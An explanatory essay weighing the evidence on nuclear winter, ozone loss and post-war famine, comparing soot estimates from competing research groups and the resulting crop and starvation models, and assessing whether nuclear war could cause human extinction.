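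Research revived in 2007, when scientists began to use models that include the oceans, the whole stratosphere and the way sunlight heats soot and makes it rise. In these models, the cooling lasted much longer than the studies of the 1980s had suggested, and a much smaller war could cause it.

| Soot injected | War it represents | Greatest global cooling | Drop in rain and snow |
|---|---|---|---|
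| 5 Tg | India and Pakistan, 100 weapons of 15 kilotons | 1 to 2 °C | Roughly 5 to 10% |
| 16 to 36 Tg | India and Pakistan, 250 weapons of 15 to 100 kilotons | 2 to 5 °C | 15 to 30% |
| 150 Tg | United States and Russia, about 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons | About 9 °C | About half |

The first row includes *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*, by Mills and colleagues (2014). In their model, the soot in the stratosphere took 8.7 years to fall to about 37 per cent of its starting amount, compared with 4 to 6.5 years in earlier studies. Volcanic particles take about two years, partly because they absorb much less sunlight and so do not lift themselves as soot does.

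The second row comes from *Rapidly expanding nuclear arsenals in Pakistan and India portend regional and global catastrophe* (2019), by Toon and his colleagues. In their scenario, set in 2025, India fires 100 weapons at Pakistani cities and Pakistan fires 150 at Indian ones. The smoke spreads around the world within weeks and cuts sunlight at the surface by 20 to 35 per cent. Recovery takes more than ten years.

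Toon and his colleagues expected India and Pakistan to have 400 to 500 warheads between them by 2025. SIPRI now estimates 360, so the war they modelled would use about 70 per cent of the two countries' combined arsenals, all against urban targets. The National Academies assume that a country would use about half of its weapons and keep the rest to deter others, and their regional scenario involves 150 warheads. Toon's figures are therefore better read as estimates for an unusually large regional war.

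*Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Coupe et al., 2019) compares the effects of 150 Tg of soot in a modern climate model with results from a 2007 model. In both, summer temperatures stayed below freezing over much of the Northern Hemisphere. The newer model simulated soot particles sticking together and growing, so they fell out of the atmosphere sooner. Even so, it showed more cooling and a larger drop in rainfall in the first few years. In the older model, the world was still about 4 °C colder after a decade.

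This world would be colder than the last ice age at its peak, at least for a few years. But Coupe and colleagues assumed the 150 Tg of soot as an input to their model, so their agreement with the older study isn't evidence that a war would produce that much. Producing it would take thousands of warheads on cities and industry. The largest scenario that the National Academies consider plausible today has 2,000 warheads, and the committee wants future scenarios to include a realistic mix of urban and other targets.

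### The ozone layer

Soot would also damage the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Many of the reactions that destroy ozone run faster in warm air, and some studies suggest that soot from a regional war could heat parts of the stratosphere by up to 80 °C. Nuclear fireballs and the fires they start also produce nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone if they rise high enough.

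Mills and colleagues found that 5 Tg of soot would cause ozone losses of 20 to 50 per cent over populated areas. Charles Bardeen and colleagues calculated in 2021 that the global loss would peak at about 75 per cent with 150 Tg. The smoke would at first shield the ground, but it would clear before the ozone recovered, exposing people and crops to extreme levels of ultraviolet light for several years.

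These ozone figures depend on the same soot estimates as the cooling figures. After the Australian fires, scientists found that smoke particles probably help turn chlorine compounds into forms that attack ozone. The National Academies note that no study of nuclear war has yet included this effect. On the other hand, Bardeen's simulations assumed pure soot, which rises faster and higher than smoke mixed with other material. The National Academies committee therefore considers all existing ozone estimates incomplete.

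### Los Alamos and its critics

The most serious challenge to the modern results came from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018) re-examined the war with 100 weapons of 15 kilotons each. Earlier studies had assumed how much soot the war would produce and how high it would rise, but they simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rising plume, and put the results into a climate model.

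They first gave their climate model the usual 5 Tg of soot in the upper troposphere, and it cooled about as much as earlier models had. But when they simulated the fires, only around 0.2 Tg of the 3.7 Tg of soot produced rose above the weather. The cooling was small, brief and mostly in the Arctic, and they concluded that a nuclear winter was highly unlikely. The 5 Tg test shows that the two sides do not disagree much about the climate. Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, likewise traces the dispute to the source of the soot and the type of fire.

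The totals of 3.7 and 5 Tg are similar only because the two groups made very different assumptions about how much soot burning fuel produces. Reisner's group deliberately assumed the worst case, in which all the carbon in the burned fuel became soot. The National Academies describe this as equivalent to 1,000 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel, whereas Toon's group used 20 grams. At 1,000 grams per kilogram, only about 3.7 Tg of fuel burned in all 100 of Reisner's fires. Producing 5 Tg of soot at 20 grams per kilogram would take 250 Tg of fuel, nearly 70 times as much. With Toon's figure, Reisner's fires would have produced less than 0.1 Tg of soot, regardless of how high it rose.

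Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University who had worked on the original scenario, published a comment with Toon and others in 2019. They objected that Reisner's group had modelled the fire on a suburb of Atlanta, which has much less to burn than a crowded city in India or Pakistan. The simulation also stopped after 40 minutes and left out the heat that condensing water adds to a plume. In *Reply to comment by Robock et al* (2019), Reisner and colleagues defended their method and stood by their conclusion, partly because of further simulations with denser fuel.

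The objection about time has some historical support. The Hamburg firestorm of 1943 peaked two to three hours after the bombing and burned for five or six. The objection about moisture is also strong. Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps concluded in 2022 that firestorm plumes need the heat from condensing water to reach the stratosphere. But an error in the plume model would not make the 5 Tg estimate correct if the cities had too little fuel.

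In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, Wagman and colleagues (2020) at Lawrence Livermore, the other main American weapons-design laboratory, tested how much the amount of fuel matters. They simulated the smoke plumes with a weather model and the climate with a global model. With 160 kilograms of fuel per square metre, all of it burned, the simulated world cooled by 1 to 1.5 °C, which ZME Science describes as about three times the effect of the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines. With 10 kilograms, close to Reisner's figure, the smoke stayed in the lower and middle troposphere, rain soon removed it, and there was no global effect.

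Wagman's results help explain both earlier findings, since each group's conclusion follows from the fuel it assumed. The results also varied with the weather. Dry air and strong winds lowered the plumes, so the same attack could have different effects on different days.

### Which inputs drive the gap

Fuel per square metre matters most, and nobody has measured it well for the cities in question. Toon's group estimated it from population, starting from about 11 tonnes of combustible material per person in rich countries and adjusting for poorer ones. Population is a crude guide, because a study of Washington, DC, found about 3 to 38 tonnes per person depending on the type of district. One inventory gives 14 to 21 kilograms per square metre for American cities as a whole, which is well below the firestorm limit, compared with estimates of about 150 to 195 kilograms for Hamburg.

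Surveys of homes in Kanpur, a large Indian city, found an average of 30 kilograms of burnable material per square metre of floor. If buildings in a dense district had four storeys and covered a third of the ground, that would be about 40 kilograms per square metre of land (30 × 4 ÷ 3), almost exactly the firestorm limit. This is only an illustration, but it suggests that many districts may lie between Reisner's figure and the 160 kilograms in Wagman's high case. Small differences in fuel could then determine whether a firestorm forms.

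How much of a city's flammable material would burn is also uncertain. Concrete does not burn, and collapsing concrete buildings can bury furniture and wood that would otherwise have burned. Reisner's group found that fires in rubble were weaker. Most climate studies nevertheless assume that every explosion over a city causes a firestorm. The National Academies consider that unlikely, and their committee knew of no climate study that had checked whether its targets met the conditions for a firestorm.

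Toon's figure of 20 grams of soot per kilogram of material burned is probably high for ordinary buildings. It is about 2.6 times the average from measured building fires and 40 times the average from forest fires. But cities also contain fuel and plastics, and burning oil from the Deepwater Horizon spill produced 39 to 53 grams per kilogram. A target area with refineries or fuel depots could therefore produce more than 20 grams per kilogram.

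The other main source of disagreement is the share of soot lofted, which was about 80 per cent in Toon's earlier work and about 5 per cent in Reisner's simulation. Together, these points favour a central estimate below 5 Tg for the war with 100 small weapons, because the high estimate requires a combination of dense fuel, nearly complete burning, a lot of soot and very little rain-out. They do not show that the effect would be negligible, and they are weaker evidence about a war between the United States and Russia. That war would involve many more fires and larger weapons, and smoke from cities farther north would have less distance to climb to the stratosphere.

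Ross puts more weight on who employs the scientists. He points out that university researchers have tended to find severe effects, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have tended to doubt them. The laboratories, he notes, benefit from policies that nuclear winter would call into question, though he adds that neither side has been politically neutral. Researchers' interests are a good reason to check their assumptions, but we can't tell from them which fuel figure is right. Wagman's paper also fits Ross's pattern poorly, since it came from a weapons laboratory and found that fires in dense cities could cause substantial cooling.

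### What wildfires and volcanoes can test

Scientists can't burn a city to test the theory of nuclear winter, so they study natural events. The eruption of Pinatubo put a large cloud of sulphate particles into the stratosphere and cooled the world by about 0.5 °C. Researchers can use it as a good check on how models respond to dimmer sunlight, which is the last step in the theory. Sulphate mostly reflects sunlight instead of absorbing it, so eruptions are much less useful for studying how soot rises.

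Satellite observations of large wildfires have confirmed that smoke can enter the stratosphere and that sunlight lifts it further. Models reproduced the rise of smoke from Australian wildfires well when about 2.5 per cent of the simulated smoke was soot and the rest was organic material. Smoke from burning buildings is probably much blacker. In one compilation of measurements, soot made up about four-fifths of its carbon particles. City smoke might therefore rise faster than the Australian smoke did.

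The National Academies also used the Australian fires to estimate what share of a fire's smoke reaches the stratosphere. They estimated that the fires produced 7.5 ± 5 Tg of smoke, of which 1.1 ± 0.9 Tg reached the stratosphere. Allowing for those error ranges, they calculated an average share of 28 per cent, with an uncertainty almost as large. Dividing the two central estimates gives only about 15 per cent. Both results are higher than Reisner's and much lower than Toon's. Many of the Australian fires were too weak to send smoke into the stratosphere, so the share from the most intense fires alone was probably larger.

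Wildfires can't show how much fuel a city contains, how rubble burns or how much soot comes from a mixture of wood, plastic and oil. All the world's wildfires together produce roughly 2 to 4 Tg of soot a year, close to the 5 Tg in the regional war, without causing a nuclear winter. That is weak evidence that the war wouldn't cause one, because wildfires are spread over the whole year and most of their smoke stays low enough for rain to remove it.

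### The National Academies and the United Nations

The National Academies' report, published in June 2025, is the most thorough recent review of the subject. Its committee had access to classified work on soot and fires, although the published report relies on open research. Congress excluded radioactive fallout from the study. The committee described four possible wars, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead, but did no modelling of its own and did not estimate their effects on the climate.

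The committee judged that scientists understand the climate relatively well but know much less about how cities would burn, what the fires would emit and how societies would respond. It also found gaps in the climate work, such as predictions for the oceans that rest on a single model. It mainly recommends a series of projects in which different groups run their models on the same war scenarios with the same inputs, as climate scientists already do for global warming. At the report's launch, committee members urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes", according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

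Either side could quote the report selectively, because it confirms that enough soot in the stratosphere would cool the whole planet but also criticises several assumptions behind the largest soot estimates. It does not endorse Reisner's conclusion that nuclear winter is highly unlikely, and it does not estimate how likely nuclear winter is.

The recommended comparison would be most useful if it began with the fires. Climate models given the same 5 Tg of soot would probably produce similar cooling, as they have before, but this would not resolve the main dispute. In a better test, the Los Alamos, Livermore and university teams would each simulate a fire until it burned out, using the same real city map, weather and explosion. Ross reports that the laboratories do not work with the university researchers. The ANFOSa project at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria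 is modelling food shortages after a nuclear war, but its results will also depend on how much soot the researchers assume.

The United Nations is preparing its own assessment, the first since 1988. In December 2024 the General Assembly set up an independent scientific panel to study the physical and social effects of nuclear war, from the first days to decades later. The UN disarmament office's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* lists climate, radiation, health, agriculture and the world economy among the panel's subjects. The panel therefore covers fallout, which Congress excluded from the American study. Britain, France and Russia voted against the proposal in committee.

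The panel has 21 experts in seven working groups and was due to meet every three months, according to The Japan Times. Onmanorama's *UN panel to examine effects of nuclear war* (2025) gave September 2025 as the date of the first meeting. In April 2026 the panel consulted governments, scientists and other organisations in New York, according to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026). UNODA's *Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* lists a session in Geneva for September. The final report is due in 2027.

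The panel will have to persuade governments that it is impartial. Nakamitsu (2026), in *Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel*, praised Ireland and New Zealand, which sponsored the resolution, as tireless advocates of nuclear disarmament. Tomonaga, a deputy chair of the panel and a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, told reporters at the start that he hoped to show that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", though none of the climate studies described here shows that. Because the working groups will partly review existing papers, the panel will also face the same gap in knowledge about urban fires as the American committee. It could still help by publishing a range of soot estimates for each war, with the assumptions behind them, instead of a single figure.

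## Crop failure and famine after a nuclear war

Soot from a nuclear war would kill far more people by ruining harvests than by exposing them to cold, because crops fail at temperatures that people survive easily. Maize and rice need a certain amount of warmth to ripen. Cooling delays spring planting and brings autumn frosts earlier, and a single frost in summer can destroy a field. Dimmer sunlight and less rain slow the growth of whatever survives. Near the northern edge of a crop's range, a few degrees of cooling can wipe out an otherwise normal harvest.

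How many people would starve depends on how much soot reached the stratosphere, which scientists dispute, and on how people used their remaining food. The best-known estimate is that a war between the United States and Russia would starve more than five billion people. Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and her colleagues published it in *Nature Food* in August 2022.

### Six wars and their harvests

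Xia's team studied five possible wars between India and Pakistan and one between the United States, Russia and their allies. Rutgers' *Even a nuclear conflict between new nuclear states would decimate crop production* describes the method. The researchers put the soot from each war into the Community Earth System Model, a climate model, and used its land component to estimate each country's harvests of maize, rice, spring wheat and soybeans. They also modelled pasture and sea fisheries. They then used United Nations food statistics to work out how many calories each country would have left.

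*How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* (Robock, Xia and colleagues, 2023) reprinted most of the results in the table. The calorie losses come from Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine*.

| Soot | Weapons used on cities | Direct deaths | Fall in calorie production | People without food at the end of year two | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
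| 5 Tg | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 7% | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 Tg | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | Between 7% and 50% | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 Tg | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | Between 7% and 50% | 1.43 billion | 21% |
| 37 Tg | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | Between 7% and 50% | 2.08 billion | 31% |
| 47 Tg | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | Up to 50% | 2.51 billion | 37% |
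| 150 Tg | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | About 90% | 5.34 billion | 80% |

*Shares are of the 6.7 billion people who lived in the countries studied in 2010.*

The 7 per cent loss is for the first five years after the smallest war, and the 90 per cent loss is for the third and fourth years after the largest. Even 7 per cent would be a bigger drop than any since the UN's records began in 1961.

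Harvests would shrink most in the middle and high latitudes, where the growing season is already short. In the 150 Tg scenario, the United States, Russia and China would each lose more than 90 per cent of their people to starvation. Argentina, Australia and New Zealand could still feed themselves, because they normally export a lot of food and the surrounding oceans would moderate the cooling.

Fishing could not make up for the lost crops. Dimmer light would slow the growth of the algae that feed the rest of the marine food chain. The National Academies cite a fisheries model in which the world's catch falls by 30 per cent after a war that puts 150 Tg of soot into the atmosphere, and eventually by 70 per cent if hungry countries fish harder in seas that are already overfished. The same model suggests that good management of fish stocks before a war could reduce the loss.

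Jonas Jägermeyr, a crop scientist at NASA, and his colleagues had already studied the 5 Tg war in 2020. They used six crop models and assumed that trade would continue, according to *Nuclear Famine* (Bivens, 2022), a report for the campaign group International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. Existing stocks and trade would largely make up for the first bad harvest, but by the fifth year supplies of maize and wheat would be down by 13 per cent worldwide, and by more than 20 per cent in 71 countries with a combined population of 1.3 billion.

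Jägermeyr's team estimated how much food supplies would shrink, and Xia's team estimated how many people would have no food. Other estimates are much larger because they count people at risk of starvation. Bivens cites a 2013 briefing paper that put up to two billion people at risk from the 5 Tg war, nearly eight times Xia's 255 million.

### From harvests to deaths

Xia's team did not try to predict how governments or hungry people would behave. They calculated how many people each country's food could support under a few fixed rules:

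- No country imports or exports food.
- People eat all the stored food within months, so by the second year they depend on new production.
- Half of the crops grown for animal feed go to people and half still go to livestock.
- As many people as possible receive 1,911 kilocalories (kcal) a day, and everyone else receives nothing.

An invented country shows how the calculation works. It has 50 million people and grows crops worth 6,000 kcal per person per day. People eat 3,000 kcal of this, animals eat 2,000 and the country exports 1,000. Every 100 kcal of feed produces 15 kcal of meat, milk and eggs. A severe nuclear winter cuts the harvest of every crop by 80 per cent.

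| Food available, kcal per person per day | Normal year | Second year after the war |
|---|---|---|
| Crops grown for people | 3,000 | 600 |
| Crops grown for export | 0 | 200 |
| Animal feed given to people | 0 | 200 |
| Meat, milk and eggs | 300 | 30 |
| Fish | 30 | 20 |
| Total | 3,330 | 1,050 |
| Left after households waste a fifth | 2,664 | 840 |

The country would have 840 kcal of food per person per day, 44 per cent of the 1,911 kcal needed to feed one person. It could feed 22 million of its 50 million people if the other 28 million got nothing. If it shared the food equally, most people would eventually starve.

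If people ate all the animal feed, the country could support 51 per cent of its population, and if households also wasted nothing, 64 per cent. Xia's team found that eating all household waste would help less in the real world, reducing the number of people without food in the 150 Tg scenario from 5.34 to 5.08 billion.

After a small war that cut its crops by 7 per cent, the same country would have about 3,900 kcal per person, more than in a normal year, because it would keep the food it normally exports and eat half of its animal feed. A neighbour that grew only 1,500 kcal per person and normally imported the rest could feed less than two-thirds of its people without those imports, even with a perfect harvest.

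Much of the hunger in Xia's 5 Tg scenario may come from the ban on trade rather than the cold. *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024) estimates that if food trade stopped in a year with normal harvests, about 6 per cent of the world's minimum calorie needs would go unmet, even with careful rationing. That is more than the 4 per cent of people without food in Xia's scenario. The comparison is rough, because Rivers and colleagues used newer data and a minimum of 2,100 kcal.

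### What the crop models leave out

A more recent study of maize, the most widely planted grain, broadly supports these estimates of crop losses. *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes* (Shi, Montes and colleagues, 2025) used the Cycles crop model and found that annual maize production would fall by 7 per cent after a war that put 5 Tg of soot into the atmosphere, and by 80 per cent after one that put 150 Tg there. Production would take 7 to 12 years to recover.

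They also included crop damage from the extra ultraviolet light that ozone loss would let through. This light would peak six to eight years after the war and could reduce maize production by about another 7 per cent. Xia's team left this damage out, and their count of people without food stops at the end of the second year, before this peak.

The agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it looks. Xia is also an author of the maize study, and much of the research relies on the same climate data, according to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn, 2026), a submission to the UN's scientific panel on nuclear war. Jehn adds that nobody has calibrated crop models for light as dim as a nuclear winter's. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University and elsewhere are growing plants in chambers under such light but have not finished. Deepak Ray, a food-security researcher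 at the University of Minnesota, told Scientific American that national crop figures also hide large regional differences.

A bigger omission is what farms need to buy, including diesel for tractors, electricity for irrigation pumps, and fertiliser made from natural gas. Robock and colleagues acknowledge that supplies of fertiliser, seeds, fuel and spare parts would probably stop, and that they did not model this. Jehn cites an estimate that shortages of inputs such as fertiliser and pesticides could cut production by up to 70 per cent, partly in addition to the losses from the climate.

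If cold and a lack of supplies each halved a harvest independently, only a quarter would remain. In practice the combined loss would be smaller, because a crop already stunted by cold cannot use much fertiliser.

Nuclear war could also disrupt labour, transport and water supplies. The National Academies warn that people fleeing the war would leave too few workers to plant and harvest. Sea ice could spread to areas that are now ice-free, such as the Yellow Sea, and obstruct shipping to important ports. Frost would also reach deeper into the ground and, according to a study Jehn cites, probably disrupt drinking water across large parts of the Northern Hemisphere.

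How much these shortages matter depends on who is fighting. A war between India and Pakistan would leave most of the world's refineries and fertiliser plants intact, but a war between the United States and Russia could destroy many of them, along with the ports and railways that move grain. This damage would cause hunger even if the burning cities produced very little soot. For comparison, Russia's conventional invasion of Ukraine in 2022 disrupted almost a third of the world's wheat market.

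### Could people still be fed?

Rivers and colleagues studied how much of the famine people could prevent in the 150 Tg scenario. By the end of the second year, the world's cropland would be 16 °C colder and would get 85 per cent less sunlight and 68 per cent less rain and snow. Their model calculated the best use of the available food for each month over ten years, first with no trade between countries and then with trade.

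| Measures, each added to those above | Needs met without food trade | Needs met with food trade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | – |
| Waste less, and redirect feed and biofuel crops to people within 6 to 12 months | 29% | 52% |
| Save stored food and meat for the coldest years | 37% | – |
| Feed people before animals and biofuel plants | 51% | 69% |
| Produce resilient foods on a large scale | 68% | 109% |

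*Needs are the world's minimum of 2,100 kcal per person per day.*

The 15 per cent in the first row is close to the 19 per cent that Xia's team found under similar assumptions, so the two groups disagree much less about the danger than their headlines suggest. They differ mainly in how much they expect people to adapt.

Without trade, using existing food better would raise the share of people fed from 15 to 51 per cent. Resilient foods, which need very little sunlight, would add another 17 percentage points. About a third of the world, roughly 2.5 billion people, would still be unfed. Trade would make resilient foods far more useful, because countries with a surplus could send it to countries that produce too little.

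The model includes five resilient foods. Farmers in the tropics would switch to crops that tolerate cool weather, build simple greenhouses and grow seaweed. Paper mills would convert wood and other plant material into sugar. Factories would feed natural gas to bacteria and turn the bacteria into a protein-rich food. The factory foods would help most in countries where the ground had frozen.

People also need protein, fats and vitamins. In *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, Pham and colleagues (2022) looked at whether a mixture of resilient foods could provide a balanced diet. Jehn takes their work as evidence that it could, though Pham and colleagues say much would depend on how well industry, energy and trade survived.

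Farmers might also gain a lot by changing what they plant. *Strategic crop relocation could substantially mitigate nuclear winter yield losses*, a 2025 preprint by Blouin, Rivers and colleagues, estimates that growing different crops in different places could roughly double the world's food production in the worst years of a severe nuclear winter. Shi and colleagues found a gain of only about 10 per cent, but the only adaptation they considered was switching to faster-maturing kinds of maize. Replacing maize with a hardier crop can help much more in places that have become too cold for any maize.

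Either change would require suitable seeds to be in each country before planting time. PreventionWeb's *Simulating unthinkable models show nuclear winter food production plunge* reports that Shi's team recommends preparing seed kits in advance, with faster-growing, cold-tolerant varieties. Farmers could not just rely on traditional local varieties, which are adapted to the pre-war climate.

### How fast new food could arrive

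The world stores enough food for about nine months, according to an estimate Jehn cites, but some countries have much less. In Rivers's model, Nigeria runs short within the first six months, and without trade most of the new foods arrive too late to help. Robock and colleagues think farmers everywhere would struggle to switch crops in the few months before reserves ran out, because they would lack seeds, fertiliser, labour and knowledge.

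Rationing would make food last longer but would be very hard to enforce. In the model, governments save food for the coldest years even though people are already going hungry. Without these savings, resilient foods add 11 percentage points instead of 17.

The amount of construction would also be enormous. Rivers and colleagues assume 190 million hectares of new greenhouses, nearly the area of Mexico. The world had roughly 1.3 million hectares in 2019. Builders would need plastic sheeting, timber and transport for nearly 150 times that area, just after the world had lost much of its industry.

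The gas-fed bacteria are further developed than most of the other ideas. Companies already produce protein from them, mostly for animal feed. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) finds that this is one of the most scalable ways for the United States to make food without farming, and concludes that industrial foods could feed the country if it had some advance warning. The report covers the United States because it is among the countries best placed to cope, so the result may not apply to countries without natural gas or a large chemical industry, or to the United States itself if its gas plants had been attacked.

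The evidence for most resilient foods comes mainly from models. Jehn says that neither physics nor current technology would prevent humanity from growing enough food in a nuclear winter, and that the main obstacles are distribution, trade and coordination. That may be true, but expanding production beyond a small factory can take years, especially when every country wants the same equipment at once. Rivers's most favourable result with trade also assumes that governments had spent $30 million to $300 million on preparations before the war. That is tiny compared with military budgets, and the research seems well worth funding even if it saved far fewer people than modelled.

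Eleven of the twelve people who wrote the Rivers study work with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit organisation that promotes resilient foods. One of them, David Denkenberger, co-founded it. ALLFED members also contributed to Jehn's submission and to Blouin's study. The organisation has an interest in finding that its solutions work, so tests by independent engineers and farmers would be valuable. But Rivers and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is a best case, and they treat their percentages as an upper limit on how many people would survive.

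Robock and his co-authors, who predict mass famine, campaign to eliminate nuclear weapons. The Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder, paid for much of their recent research.

### Whether countries would keep trading

ALLFED's own researchers have produced some of the strongest evidence against the assumption that trade would continue. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues modelled the food trade network in *Food Trade Disruption After Global Catastrophes* (2025) and found that a sharp loss of sunlight could cut imports by 50 to 100 per cent in many countries.

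Governments tend to stop food exports when they fear a shortage. During the rice crisis of 2007–2008, India, Vietnam and other exporters restricted exports to protect their own consumers. Importers then rushed to buy what was left, and the price roughly tripled even though the world's harvest was good. A government facing a real famine would be under far more pressure to stop food exports.

Exporters would still have some reasons to sell. Australia, for example, could have spare wheat but imports most of its fuel, so it would gain by trading wheat for fuel. Rivers and colleagues add that countries are more likely to export if they know they can produce more food. A complete end to trade therefore seems too pessimistic an assumption for a regional war, but it is more plausible after a 150 Tg war, when many of the biggest exporters in the Northern Hemisphere would have nothing left to sell.

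Neither Xia's group nor Rivers's modelled what hungry people would do. In Xia's calculation, people who get no food don't try to take it from others. Rivers's model leaves out riots, hoarding and continued fighting. Robock and colleagues say that people without food would probably attack those who had it, causing more deaths, and expect "flotillas of hungry people" to sail south.

### Is five billion too high or too low?

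The estimate may be too high, mainly because it is based on a scenario in which people adapt little. In that scenario, half of the animal feed still goes to livestock while most of humanity starves, countries don't trade food, and farmers don't switch crops. Many people could also live for months on less than 1,911 kcal a day if they became less active.

Other assumptions make the estimate too low. The calculation assumes that, within each country, nobody eats more than the minimum and no food goes to people who later starve. In a real famine, rich and well-armed people would eat more than their share, and disease would kill many of those weakened by hunger. Farms would also lack fuel and fertiliser, and poor harvests would continue after the second year. The world's population has also grown by more than a billion since 2010, although farmers now produce more food.

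The assumption of no trade probably makes the estimates too high for the smaller wars. For a war that put 150 Tg of soot into the stratosphere and wrecked the industry of several major powers, some errors make the estimate too high and others make it too low, and five billion deaths is believable. But a war between the United States and Russia might produce much less soot than that.

Xia's results also cover smaller amounts of soot, so they are still useful to readers who doubt the soot estimates. If the largest war lofted 47 Tg of soot instead of 150, a drop of more than two-thirds, the number of people without food would fall by only about half, to about 2.5 billion under the same rules. At 5 Tg, the number would be 255 million, many of them in countries that depend on imports. If Reisner's group at Los Alamos is right that a regional war would loft only about 0.2 Tg, the cooling would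 do little harm to harvests. Most of the hunger outside the war zone would then come from closed borders, high prices and lost supplies.

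## Whether nuclear war could kill everyone

In Xia's worst scenario, more than five billion people run out of food, but about 1.3 billion still have enough. Humanity would go extinct only if these people died too, including farmers thousands of kilometres from the nearest target, in countries that normally export most of what they grow.

A war that killed 99 per cent of humanity would leave about 80 million people, perhaps as many as were alive 3,000 years ago, and one that killed 99.9 per cent would leave about eight million. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that killing everyone would be far worse than killing 99 per cent, because it would also prevent every later generation from existing. In *Nuclear winter and human extinction* (2012), the researcher Carl Shulman found that people had written at length about the ethics but almost nothing about how likely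 a nuclear war would be to kill everyone.

The last survivors could also be too few to keep going. The minimum viable population is the smallest group with a good chance of lasting. Inbreeding, an accident at sea or a run of bad harvests can wipe out a smaller group. Nobody knows the figure for humans, but estimates usually run from about 1,000 to 5,000. History suggests that these estimates are cautious. The Polynesians who settled New Zealand around 1300 probably numbered in the hundreds, and Aboriginal Tasmanians, perhaps several thousand people, lived cut off from the mainland for at least 8,000 years. But these groups knew how to live off the land, and many survivors of a nuclear war would not. Survivors would also need to find each other, since 5,000 people scattered in a hundred groups of fifty might all die out.

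A community that survived the first ten years or so would have better prospects, because the climate would be warming and harvests improving.

### How far each cause could reach

Blast and fire could destroy most of the world's large cities but very little of its land. If each of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads burned 100 square kilometres, more than eight times the area of the Hiroshima fire, and none of the fires overlapped, they would cover 1.2 million square kilometres, less than 1 per cent of the Earth's land. No country would have warheads to spare for the towns and villages where billions of people live.

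Fallout reaches much further. A weapon that explodes near the ground sucks up soil, which mixes with radioactive debris and comes down over the following hours and days, mostly downwind. This early fallout is intense but fades quickly. As a rule of thumb, the radiation drops to a tenth each time the time since the explosion increases sevenfold. A place receiving 10 sieverts an hour one hour after the explosion, enough to give someone in the open a lethal dose within the hour, would receive 1 sievert an hour after seven hours, 0.1 after two days and 0.01 after two weeks. People who spent those two weeks in a good cellar would avoid most of the dose.

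The largest American test, Castle Bravo in 1954, had a yield of 15 megatons. The US Atomic Energy Commission said it contaminated about 18,000 square kilometres so badly that survival might have depended on shelter or evacuation. If the world's weapons totalled 3,000 megatons, which is probably too high, and all of them exploded on the ground, they would contaminate 3.6 million square kilometres that badly at the same ratio, or about 2.4 per cent of the world's land. Attacks on nuclear reactors and waste stores would add longer-lived contamination to some areas.

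Finer debris rises higher and spreads around the world, losing most of its radioactivity before it lands. Governments exploded about 440 megatons in atmospheric weapons tests between 1945 and 1980. The UN's scientific committee on radiation put the average person's dose from these tests in the worst year, 1963, at a little over 0.1 millisieverts, compared with about 2.4 millisieverts a year from natural sources. Even a hundred times the 1963 dose would be far below the roughly 4,000 millisieverts that kills about half of the people exposed when received quickly. It would cause many cancers, but it would not stop people from living long enough to have children.

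People lived through the last ice age with stone tools and animal skins, so cold alone would not kill everyone. Ozone loss would let in more ultraviolet light, which would burn skin and damage eyes, but people could cover up and work near dawn and dusk. Cold and ozone loss would threaten survival mainly by reducing food.

Disease would kill many people weakened by hunger. But an infection needs new people to infect, and measles, for example, dies out in isolated populations of fewer than a few hundred thousand. Distance would also protect many communities from violence. Attackers who seized a community's food would usually live on it themselves, so the fighting would affect who survived more than whether anyone survived.

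This leaves famine as the most likely way for a nuclear war to kill nearly everyone. To kill everyone, the famine would have to reach even the places with the most food to spare.

### "Cannot be excluded"

The best-known scientific warning of extinction is *Long-Term Biological Consequences of Nuclear War* (1983), which the biologist Paul Ehrlich and his colleagues published in the first months of nuclear winter research. They wrote that the human population could conceivably fall to prehistoric levels or below, and that extinction "cannot be excluded". They presented this as the consensus of a scientific meeting. They expected many months of sub-freezing temperatures, darkness and near-lethal radiation, at least in the Northern Hemisphere, and thought the Southern Hemisphere could suffer too.

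In a longer passage quoted in *Message of the late President Andropov to IPPNW*, the scientists go further and suggest that there might eventually be no survivors in the Northern Hemisphere. They also say that almost any realistic superpower war would be "likely" to bring an extinction of species at least as severe as the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs.

Modern climate models still show soot spreading into the Southern Hemisphere. But the prediction of sudden, extreme cold came from the early models, and the superpowers of the 1980s had far more weapons than exist today. The comparison with the dinosaurs also looks badly exaggerated. In 2017, Charles Bardeen and his colleagues modelled the asteroid's effects using 15,000 Tg of soot, the amount geologists estimate from deposits of the time and a hundred times the 150 Tg in the largest nuclear war scenario.

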